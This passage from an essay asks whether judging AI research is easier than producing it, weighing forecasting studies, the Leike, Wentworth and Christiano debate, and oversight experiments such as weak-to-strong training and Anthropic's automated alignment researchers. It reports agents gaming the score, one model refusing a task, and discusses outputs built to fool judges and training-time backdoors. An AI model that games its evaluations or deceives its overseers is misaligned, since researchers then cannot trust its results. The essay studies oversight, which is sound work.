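| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on every scale, while the human ideas lost 0.6 points on the overall score and almost nothing on the other scales. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, that lead could be due to chance. The difference in how far the scores fell is much harder to explain by chance.

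The early ratings were also nearly useless for predicting which ideas within each group would do better. Expected effectiveness had a correlation with effectiveness after the experiments of 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ideas. For overall scores, the correlations were −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With so few ideas, each correlation is uncertain by 0.4 or more in either direction, and reviewers' scores are noisy, so there could be a modest link but probably not a strong one.

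The reviewers' comments suggest a reason for the drop in scores. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote that the paper's worth was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out." Afterwards, they could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or hadn't been compared with earlier work. Small changes to the plans explain little of the drop. For six AI ideas, the researchers had replaced human raters with automatic scoring to save money, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

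The later scores aren't a perfect answer key either. The AI ideas' novelty scores fell by a point, although running an experiment can't make an idea less original. The second set of reviewers may have known of earlier work that the first had missed, or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else.

Wen and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on 33 pairs from these projects, each comparing a new idea with an existing method. It was right on 21, or 63.6 per cent. The results were unpublished, so they couldn't have been in the model's training data. But random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

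### Betting on replications

Researchers do much better when they forecast whether a published finding will replicate. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects covering 103 findings, mostly from psychology and economics. The forecasters answered a survey and then traded in a prediction market. Each contract paid out only if a particular finding replicated, so its price served as the group's estimate of the probability that the finding would replicate.

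The markets were right about 73 per cent of the findings and the surveys about 66 per cent. Since 49 per cent of the findings replicated, always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time. The forecasters were too optimistic overall, with an average market price of 0.63, but 28 of the 31 findings that the markets expected to fail did fail. About a third of the findings that the markets expected to replicate also failed. Survey forecasts also correlated with outcomes in a later study, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, with a correlation of 0.48 across 26 replications.

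This question is easier because the experiment has already worked once and the paper reports how strong the evidence was. The usual measure is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. In Gordon and colleagues' data, 74 per cent of the findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with only 28 per cent of the rest. Someone who predicted that only the first group would replicate would have been right about 73 per cent of the time, as often as the markets.

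*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports a similar result from a later project. Forecasts from p-values alone were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for surveys and 69 per cent for final market prices. The forecasters may have noticed other things, but much of their success could have come from reading the p-values.

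In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021) had 39 participants, mostly academics, use a survey and a prediction market to forecast whether data would support 22 new hypotheses about what makes groups innovate in an online game. Neither the survey answers nor the final market prices had a statistically significant correlation with the results. The average price was 0.58, but the data supported only 6 of the 22 hypotheses. If a price above 0.5 counts as a prediction of support, the market was right on 11 hypotheses, while predicting no support for all 22 would have been right on 16.

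The sample is small, and Viganola and colleagues mention an earlier project in which forecasts of new effects correlated at 0.71 with the results. So researchers can sometimes forecast new results, but their record with replications isn't good evidence that they usually can.

The choices also differ in difficulty. Someone forecasting whether published findings will hold up has to separate solid effects from flukes. Wen and colleagues' specialists had to choose between methods that might both work and that someone had considered good enough to include in the same comparison.

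Replication is also an imperfect answer key. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, studied a project that repeated 274 effects and applied thirteen measures of success. They found that one original study and one replication, at typical sizes, often provide too little information for a firm conclusion. Some of the forecasts marked wrong may therefore have been right.

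### What a winning score leaves open

A benchmark score shows only how well a method does on what the benchmark measures. Even Wen and colleagues' labels depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. Each benchmark counts equally, so a method that wins narrowly on two and loses badly on a third is labeled the better idea, though a user who cared mostly about the third would disagree.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a broader skill by having models design a series of experiments while a separate AI system wrote the code. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and on the other seven it was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert who had tried each one. But Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen the problems and supplied a clear score. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the older Opus 5.0 fell by about half, though with so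 few tasks the drop could be chance. They also had a model assess 540 of the AI systems' submissions for originality, and it labeled none as having a component new to the literature.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models read recent papers and propose 415 small experiments of their own choosing. The models set a threshold for each result and forecast whether it would pass, and another AI system then attempted all the experiments. The forecasts were better than using the average pass rate. The models also ranked their proposals, and their first choice was the one AI auditors valued most 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. However, Kanke found no evidence that the models' rankings did better than taking the experiment each model had written down first, which was usually an obvious next step.

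The less obvious experiments passed less often. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, proposed two thirds of the experiments that AI reviewers judged to be both non-obvious and more than a check of the original paper. Of those two models' sound experiments, 25 per cent passed, compared with 52 per cent for two Anthropic models, partly because the OpenAI models set stricter tests. A funder who backed the proposals most likely to pass would have favoured the safer ones, even though many of the failures were informative.

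Suppose two teams propose deception probes, and a forecaster correctly predicts that the second will score higher on the 1,000 test conversations from the invented paper. That saves the work of building the first. But in those conversations the model lies only when told to, so the second probe might score higher by detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. A forecaster who predicted scores perfectly would still choose it.

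## Is judging research easier than producing it?

Reviewers and forecasters make many mistakes about research, but so do the people who carry it out. If judging research is still much easier than producing it, a few people could supervise a lot of AI research by reading the results and keeping the good ones. Jan Leike's essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* relies on judging being easier, and he argues for this mainly by example.

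### Where judging looks easier

Leike argues that judging work is often easier than producing it. A sport is worth watching only if most of the audience can tell who is ahead and recognise a brilliant move, even though few of them could play it. People who could never build a smartphone can say which of two they prefer. Managers have to check employees' work in less time than it took to do, and a company whose promotions and dismissals were no better than random would lose out to its competitors. Leike also cites formal problems in computer science and academic research. For research, he relies on the agreement between NeurIPS committees, which is only modestly better than chance.

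Leike also grants that judging is sometimes harder than producing. It is easier to sign one's name than to tell whether a signature is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. When he repeated the argument in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), an audience member pointed out that digital signatures are easier to check than to forge, since anyone can check one but nobody can forge one without the secret key. Cryptographers designed them that way, so how easy something is to judge can depend on how its makers designed it.

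Leike says these cases strongly suggest that alignment research is easier to judge than to produce, though he doesn't claim they prove it. But in most of them the judge can see a score or use the product. Football has a scoreboard, and a phone's owner notices a poor battery within a week. Leike's own example of a market where judging isn't easier is nutritional supplements. Buyers can't test them without laboratory equipment, so they go by how they feel after taking them, and poor products often flood the market. Judging a paper on how to control a much more capable AI system seems closer to judging a supplement than to judging a phone.

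### P and NP

A computer needs fewer than a hundred additions to check whether a proposed selection from a list of a hundred large whole numbers adds up to a given total. Finding a selection that does is much harder. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, or about 10³⁰, and a computer that tried a billion of them a second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. Faster methods exist, but the time that all known methods take still grows exponentially as the list gets longer.

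Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems like this into classes. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check within such a limit, as it can check a proposed selection from the list. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer can check an answer to a problem in P by solving the problem itself.

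Most researchers believe that P and NP are different classes, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, about calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that people had considered this conjecture a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s. Five days after the proofs were released, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, still treated a solution to P versus NP as hypothetical.

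If P and NP differ, as Leike assumes, then some problems are harder to solve than to check. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that NP is defined to include only problems whose solutions are easy to check. So even if P ≠ NP, we wouldn't know how many of the problems people care about are easy to check.

Wentworth thinks judging work is usually not easier than producing it. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he imagines shopping for the fridge that best serves his long-term values. He couldn't write a test that only the right fridge would pass, because he doesn't understand those values well enough. He also imagines a hundred workers who each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty. When it fails, the worker who made a backup connector can't tell, even in hindsight, whether the connector was to blame. When Wentworth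 reads a biology paper, he can look for signs of incompetent fraud or statistical fishing, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to show that its result is correct.

Another commenter replied that choosing a fridge isn't a problem in the technical sense, so it is misleading to say it falls outside NP. That seems right, but the objection applies equally to Leike's and Wentworth's use of P and NP, because deciding whether a research project was worth doing isn't a problem in that sense either.

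Maier describes a project with both kinds of question. Since 22 November, a company has been running AI agents on P versus NP in public, and no claim counts until the proof checker Lean accepts it. After about twenty hours, Lean had accepted 457 lemmas, or intermediate results, from the 117 agents. Lean can establish whether the proof of each lemma is correct, but Maier sees nothing in the numbers to suggest that the agents are any closer to resolving P versus NP.

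The definition of NP requires short, checkable evidence only for "yes" answers. If no selection from the list adds up to the total, nobody knows of a short piece of evidence that would always show it. Reviewing has a similar asymmetry. Leike points out in his talk that a bug is much easier to check than to find when the report includes the line of code and an input that triggers it. But a confirmed report shows only that the code has a flaw. To approve the code, a reviewer has to conclude that no serious flaws remain, and no single line of code or test input can show that.

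### A program that stops

Wentworth also gives an example in which producing is easier than judging. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. For example, a program can print "hello" and then stop. But no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program halts.

The proof assumes that a perfect halt-checker exists. Someone could then write a program that passes its own code to the checker, loops forever if the output is "halts", and stops if the output is "runs forever". Either output is wrong, so a perfect checker can't exist. Running a program and waiting can't replace the checker, because a program that hasn't stopped after a year may stop tomorrow.

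Paul Christiano doubted that this mattered for delegating work, because a customer only has to recognise some of the good submissions, not judge every possible one. Suppose he asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops if it finds one. He can't tell whether it will ever stop, so he asks for another. Likewise, a customer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall would need very precise instruments to judge a pile of 6.0000001 inches, but can ask for a taller one.

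This answers the halting example, but it makes the producer's job harder, because the work now has to be good and the customer has to be able to see that it is. That second requirement adds almost no work for halting programs, but for a very capable AI system it might rule out every design that anyone knows how to build.

Wentworth was more worried about a producer who searches for work that will fool the judge. Such a producer would submit a program that plainly seems to halt but doesn't, and the customer would see no reason to send it back, as they might with a puzzling one.

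Christiano proposed also using AI to look for the flaws. Someone sabotaging a large program can hide a flaw anywhere in it, so defenders have to search all of it. But once someone finds the flaw, others can usually confirm it. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He asked for an example of a security hole that is hard to confirm even then.

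Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such examples even if they were common, so the lack of them is weak evidence. He cited juries as indirect evidence that they exist, because juries hear each lawyer point out the holes in the other's case and are still notoriously unreliable. Christiano answered that people could look for less extreme cases, where confirming a flaw takes one, ten or a hundred hours. In software, they could also test whether a flaw is real by carrying out the attack.

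Christiano's side of this argument seems stronger for software, because an attack either works or doesn't. But when the dispute is about what a probe's results imply for a system that nobody can safely test, neither side can settle it by carrying out an attack. Another participant pointed out that even with software, a reviewer can confirm and fix one reported flaw after another and still not know whether any remain.

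### Flaws that buyers miss

Consumer products are the most favorable of Leike's examples for the claim that judging is easier than producing, but Wentworth disputes even those. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he considers his keyboard, desk, carpet and fridge. He expects that researching any one of them thoroughly would usually reveal a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to have fixed. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws because buyers don't notice them.

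His best-known example is a portable air conditioner that he found near the top of Amazon's customer rankings, with 4.7 stars out of 5. As he explains in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, it draws air from the room, cools some of it, and blows the rest, now hot, out of the window through a single hose. Warm air then leaks in from outside to replace the air blown out. A second hose would prevent this by bringing in outdoor air to carry the heat away.

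Wentworth and Christiano then argued about how much the missing hose matters. One estimate, that it reduces the machine's efficiency by 20 to 30 per cent, came largely from official energy ratings. Wentworth reports in *Preregistration* that the test behind those ratings gives 80 per cent of its weight to conditions in which it is only 1.6 °C warmer outside than inside. Leaking air does little harm in such mild weather. So a buyer who distrusted the star ratings and checked the official figure would still have relied on a flawed proxy.

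Other people thought Wentworth was asking too much of shoppers. They argued that anyone willing to spend enough time could find improvements to almost any product, but a buyer with a few minutes only needs to choose something that makes life better. One commenter said that learning more about popular products had mostly shown them clever ideas they would never have thought of. Another said it is much easier to tell that a chair is comfortable than to make one. Wentworth replied that he had often noticed his neck getting sore at a desk, and only then worked out that the screen was at an awkward angle.

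A supporter of Christiano's position objected that Wentworth was attacking the idea that judging is easy, when the slogan is only that judging is easier than producing. Hidden flaws in a fridge would refute the slogan only if building a better fridge were easier than noticing the flaws. This is a fair point about the slogan, but someone who plans to rely on a safety technique needs to know about its flaws whether or not they could have invented a better technique.

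### Four claims in one slogan

Part of the trouble is that people use "evaluation is easier than generation" for at least four different claims:

1. Judging a piece of work costs less than producing it.
2. Judges can recognise work that is better than any they could produce.
3. Judges rarely accept bad work.
4. Judges stay reliable when somebody selects the work to please them.

Papers take months to write and hours to review, which is good evidence that judging research usually takes less work than producing it. But that comparison means little without a required level of accuracy, since a random verdict would be quicker still. Wentworth remarked that reviewing seems easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that if missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that on the same terms nobody would be competent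 to write papers. They may both be right, in which case the difference in effort narrows as the required accuracy rises. A reviewer who had to be sure that the invented probe detects deception might have to run most of the experiments that its developers should have run.

Learning to judge can also take a lot of effort. One participant in a related discussion guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had already spent learning to recognise a good cipher, including working out the attacks it would have to withstand. Even then, nobody knew how to prove that AES was secure. Christiano still thought that recognising a good cipher is unquestionably easier than inventing one. That is less obvious if the earlier effort counts as part of judging, although that effort also helped the designers.

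People can clearly recognise work beyond their own ability when there is something like an answer key. Chess fans can see that a grandmaster has won, and Lean can check a proof that none of its users could have found. Peer review is weaker evidence of this ability. Reviewers agree more often than chance would predict, but they are usually researchers who could have written many of the papers they review, so the NeurIPS experiments didn't test whether anyone can recognise research far better than their own.

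Most of the evidence is against the claim that judges rarely accept bad work. Fewer than half of the 103 published findings that Gordon and colleagues pooled replicated. Some of the failed replications may have missed real effects, but probably too few to support the claim. Leike doesn't defend the claim. In a discussion with Christiano and Wentworth, he said people were unlikely to be able to tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or even to avoid accepting any bad ones, though he wasn't certain they would fail at this with the first AI systems that do useful alignment research.

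He puts more hope in judges who have AI assistants. In an experiment he describes in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, people who could read a model's criticisms found 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone. But the task wasn't hard for people even without help, and those who had help may still have missed some flaws.

In his talk, Leike proposes a way to measure how much such assistants help. Researchers take a real answer from an AI system, make a second version with a subtle flaw, and show each judge only one version. Then they compare how often judges find the flaw with and without assistance. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they have an answer key. An audience member worried that judges might learn to spot signs of tampering rather than the flaw itself. The method also can't measure how well judges catch flaws that nobody knows how to plant.

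The claim that judges stay reliable when someone is trying to please them has the least support. In Goldberg and colleagues' trial, padding peer reviews with useless text raised their scores. Leike warns that work designed to fool the judge may be much harder to assess. Programs that play Go better than any human had simple weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. He also notes that someone can plant a backdoor, a hidden way of triggering bad behaviour, in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would find nothing wrong in the training code.

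Leike's other caveat is about code that might be malicious, which reviewers can't safely run and have to judge by reading alone. He admits that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it, in which case even the claim that judging takes less effort than producing would fail.

### One sound proposal in a hundred

A judge who makes few mistakes can still approve mostly bad work. Suppose 1 research proposal in 100 is sound, and a judge is right 90 per cent of the time about sound and unsound proposals alike. Out of 10,000 proposals, the judge approves 90 of the 100 sound ones and, by mistake, 990 of the 9,900 unsound ones. Only 8.3 per cent of the 1,080 approved proposals are sound.

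The judge is still useful. Approved proposals are eight times as likely to be sound as proposals in the original pool, and only about 1 in 900 of the rejected proposals was sound. A laboratory that tests only the approved proposals avoids nearly nine tenths of the testing. But if it relies on one approved proposal without testing it, it will be wrong more than nine times in ten.

A second judge with the same accuracy would help if the two judges' mistakes were unrelated. The second would approve 81 of the remaining sound proposals and 99 of the unsound ones, so 45 per cent of the proposals approved by both would be sound. A third such judge would raise that to 88 per cent. But if all three judges make the same mistakes, the second and third may approve the same 990 unsound proposals that the first approved.

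The judge could also be stricter. Leike argues that avoiding bad proposals matters much more than catching every good one, because AI systems can always generate more. If a judge approved only 30 of the 100 sound proposals but just 10 of the unsound ones, 75 per cent of the approvals would be sound. That would require the judge to approve only about one in a thousand unsound proposals.

Better proposals would help too. If half the proposals were sound, 90 per cent of those the original judge approved would be sound. How far to trust an approval therefore depends on both the judge and who or what produced the work.

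### The best of a hundred

A judge often has to pick the best proposal rather than approve or reject each one. Suppose quality and the judge's scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4. For comparison, Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation of 0.22 between reviewers' scores and later citations among rejected papers.

Among 100 proposals, the highest score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.4 between score and quality, a proposal's quality is on average 0.4 times as far above the mean as its score. So the top-scoring proposal is on average about 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 standard deviation above the mean in quality, while the best of the 100 is about 2.5 above.

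A gain of one standard deviation is useful, since a proposal at that level is better than about five out of six. But the winner has roughly one chance in seven of being worse than average. If only the best 1 per cent of proposals are sound, the winner has about an 8 per cent chance of being one of them (unrelated to the earlier 8 per cent). A judge like this can help a laboratory decide what to try next, but it can't show that the chosen proposal is safe to rely on.

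Generating more proposals helps less than improving the judge. The highest of 10,000 scores is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so with a correlation of 0.4 between scores and quality, the winner's quality is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Raising the correlation to 0.6 would achieve about the same with the original 100 proposals.

All this assumes that very large scoring errors almost never happen, as a bell curve implies. Suppose instead that each proposal, whatever its quality, has a 1 in 100 chance of fooling the judge and outscoring all the ordinary ones. In a batch of 100, the chance that at least one proposal does this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. When that happens, the winner is on average no better than a proposal drawn at random. Over many batches, the winners' average quality falls from 1 standard deviation above the mean to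 about 0.37.

With 1,000 proposals, at least one is almost certain to fool the judge, and choosing the highest-scoring proposal becomes no better than choosing one at random. Searching through more proposals has made the result worse. A trial of 50 proposals might not reveal the problem, because there is a 60 per cent chance that none of them would fool the judge. If bad proposals are more likely than good ones to fool the judge, the winner will on average be worse than a random pick. This could easily happen when developers train an AI system on the judge's scores, since the training rewards whatever raises them.

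### Knowing how the work was made

Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, this would be bad news even if humans did all of it. A person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else to use the solution, because nobody else could tell whether it was any good, so every AI developer would have to find its own. Anyone who thinks human researchers can make progress together seems to be assuming that they can judge one another's work.

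The usual reply is that people who judge research rely on more than the work itself. They may know that the author has been right before, is trying to find the truth, and would be embarrassed by a mistake. Human proposals may contain honest errors, but usually nobody has searched through thousands of versions for the one whose errors reviewers are least likely to notice.

Wentworth made a similar point by counting. Of all the possible ten-page documents that a reviewer would take for a good alignment proposal, only a tiny fraction are good, because being good is a demanding condition beyond looking good. Another participant illustrated this with made-up numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible documents look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, a promising document drawn at random is almost certainly wrong.

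Christiano objected that the same argument would apply to proposals written by people and imply that nearly all the persuasive ones are bad. He thought this was partly true but no substitute for asking how well people can evaluate claims. Wentworth answered that human authors know how they arrived at a proposal, so they can trust the process as well as the result. If they explain their thinking clearly, their readers can also trust the process to some extent. He thought an AI system could more easily fake a line of reasoning that people would find convincing.

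This reply weakens Leike's argument. When researchers adopt one another's good ideas, they show that people can judge work when they also know something about its author, but not that people could judge the same work from a source that had learned what reviewers like. In the earlier calculation, when half of all proposals were sound, 90 per cent of those the judge approved were sound. When only 1 in 100 proposals was sound, the figure for the same judge was 8 per cent.

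The argument still has some force, because researchers sometimes accept work from people they don't know or trust. A mathematician, for example, can check a stranger's proof line by line. Christiano thought the answer also depended on the time available. In a short evaluation, he considered it obviously easier to fool the judge than to do good work, but in a long one with well-informed critics looking for flaws, he expected good work to soon become easier. He added that this depends on the kind of work. Nobody in the discussion offered a measurement.

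### Two papers a month

Leike's comparison of 1,000 hours of writing with 12 hours of reviewing also depends on papers taking a long time to write. If AI cut the writing to ten hours, reviewing a paper would take longer than writing it, even though reviewing had become no harder.

Something like this has already happened at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic scholarly standards, which is much less work than reviewing them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who went well beyond it. AI tools have removed that limit. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and those 40,363 generated almost 9,000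 support tickets.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time with low-quality papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. In October, the cap's first month, arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

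Avasthi (2026) accepts that the volunteer moderators have a hard problem but objects to capping submissions, because a cap limits how much science people can post to what the moderators have time to check. Someone whose AI agents run analyses overnight may have more than two good papers in a month, and even rejected submissions count towards the limit. But without a cap, or many more moderators, careful authors would keep waiting behind the people who submit the most.

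A flood of submissions would also give readers less reason to trust an approved paper, even if judges had time to read everything and remained just as accurate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers are sound and a judge is again right 90 per cent of the time. The judge approves 90 sound papers and 90 unsound ones, so half of the approved papers are sound. If submissions double and all the new ones are unsound, the same judge approves 90 sound papers and 190 unsound ones, and the sound share falls to 32 per cent. arXiv's totals don't show how many of its extra papers are unsound, and some are surely good.

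## What do alignment experiments show when a score is supplied?

Researchers can put a person or a weak AI system in charge of a stronger one and measure the results. This tests more directly how well anyone would oversee an AI system that knows more than they do, which arguments about fridges, ciphers and air conditioners can't show. Measuring the results requires an answer key, which the overseer of a superhuman system would not have. Researchers get one by choosing tasks they can already mark and hiding the answers from the overseer.

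### Overseers who don't know the answers

Ajeya Cotra proposed one such design in 2021 under the name "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the result at the end. As an example, Cotra asks whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or a medical journal.

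Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simpler version that replaced the experts with stored answers to multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to read. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

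Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam data and suggested a less encouraging explanation. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the assistant on the rest. Suppose a participant knows 40 answers out of 100, and the assistant is right on 70 per cent of any set of questions. Copying it on the other 60 adds 42 correct answers, for a total of 82. That is 12 points above the assistant's score, about the advantage Bowman and colleagues found, even though the participant hasn't assessed any arguments. The advantage disappears if the assistant knows everything the participant knows.

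In the data, participants who went beyond one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. That fits the explanation, though people may also have talked longer about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own, telling participants that the model was usually but not always right. Neither of the simple aids they tested helped overall. Reading arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in those answers even when they were false.

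Researchers still use the basic design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user who can't reliably check the outcome guides a model, and an expert who took no part in the work judges how well the final document matches what the user wanted.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Experiments with people are slow, and it is hard to find people whose knowledge falls short of a model's by the right amount. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, avoided both problems by using a small language model as the overseer. Their method has three steps:

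1. Train a small model on correct labels for some task, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a much larger model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on the correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

They summarise the outcome as the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the student's score minus the teacher's, divided by the best possible score minus the teacher's. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent, and the copy with correct labels 90 per cent. The student has gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that scores the same as its teacher gets 0, and one that matches the copy with correct labels gets 1.

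The PGR can mislead when the gap between the teacher and the copy is small. If the teacher scores 80 per cent, the student 83 and the copy 84, the PGR is 0.75, but one more mistake by the student in every hundred answers would cut it to 0.5.

Training rewards a student for matching its teacher's labels, so the student might copy the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better because a large model has already learned a great deal from reading text. The teacher then only has to show which parts of the student's knowledge are wanted, rather than teach the task.

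Results varied by task. On 22 language benchmarks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR was about 0.25. It rose to nearly 0.8 when Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. On the third task, predicting which of several ChatGPT responses people preferred, the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. That task is the closest of the three to judging research, because its "correct" labels are people's opinions.

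The experimenters had the correct labels for the new examples, which the teacher never saw. Burns and colleagues say they checked results against those labels many times while developing their methods, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Students often improve early in training and then get worse as they pick up the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but finding that point requires the correct labels.

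Burns and colleagues describe two further differences between their experiments and the problem of supervising superhuman models. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may copy human mistakes more easily than today's large models copy those of small ones. Today's models were also trained on text by people who could do the tasks in the experiments, whereas nobody has written text that shows superhuman performance.

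### Nine agents and 800 hours

PGR makes weak-to-strong training an outcome-gradable research problem, meaning that a program can score the results by a single agreed measure. Few alignment problems can be scored this way. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents do the research.

Anthropic set up nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and access to a remote program that returned a PGR for each submission. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student model had four billion. The main task was to say which of two chatbot answers was better.

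Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then worked a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. If the teacher scored 60 per cent and the best possible score was 90 per cent, the researchers' method would bring the student to about 67 per cent and the agents' method to about 89 per cent.

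Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and scored 0.68. Another scored 0.78 by estimating how likely the teacher was to be wrong on each example and combining the teacher's label with the student's own prediction. The agents did better when each began with a different, vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

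The comparison with the two researchers was uneven. They had a week and tuned existing methods, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked. As Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, acknowledge in their technical account of the study, this let them use the final test much as a student uses practice exams, so 0.97 probably overstates how good the method is. (Agents sometimes gamed the score, both here and in a follow-up study in August, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.)

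Tests on other tasks are therefore better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematical answers and computer code, changing only the methods' settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice the human result. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

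The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training system. The score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had reached 0.78, so they may never have tested the 0.97 method at that scale. They suspect they drew out the model's own opinions badly, because they tried only one simple way of asking for them. They also say the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular models and data they started with.

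Some of the successful methods followed directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic suggests that agents may not need much research taste if they can try enough ideas. This depends on a good score, because poor judging loses most of the benefit of having many ideas, as in the earlier bell-curve example.

Wen and colleagues also report that understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. That supports the claim that judging a method takes less work than producing one, at least when a program has already shown that the method works. The researchers expect later agents to produce ideas that are harder to check.

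### Ten alignment failures

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad model behaviour that already had benchmarks and asked agents to reduce them. The ten included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for a goal instead of doing what the user wants). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model for up to 48 hours.

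Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a model's initial score and a perfect score a method closed. If a model avoids deception in 40 per cent of test cases before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method has closed half of the gap. This measure differs from PGR because its ceiling is a perfect score, which the model may be unable to reach.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. For three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the product of the three shares. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on the third would score 43 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 63. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark would score zero, however well it did on the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly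 made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports that the share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking, with deception at 82 per cent.

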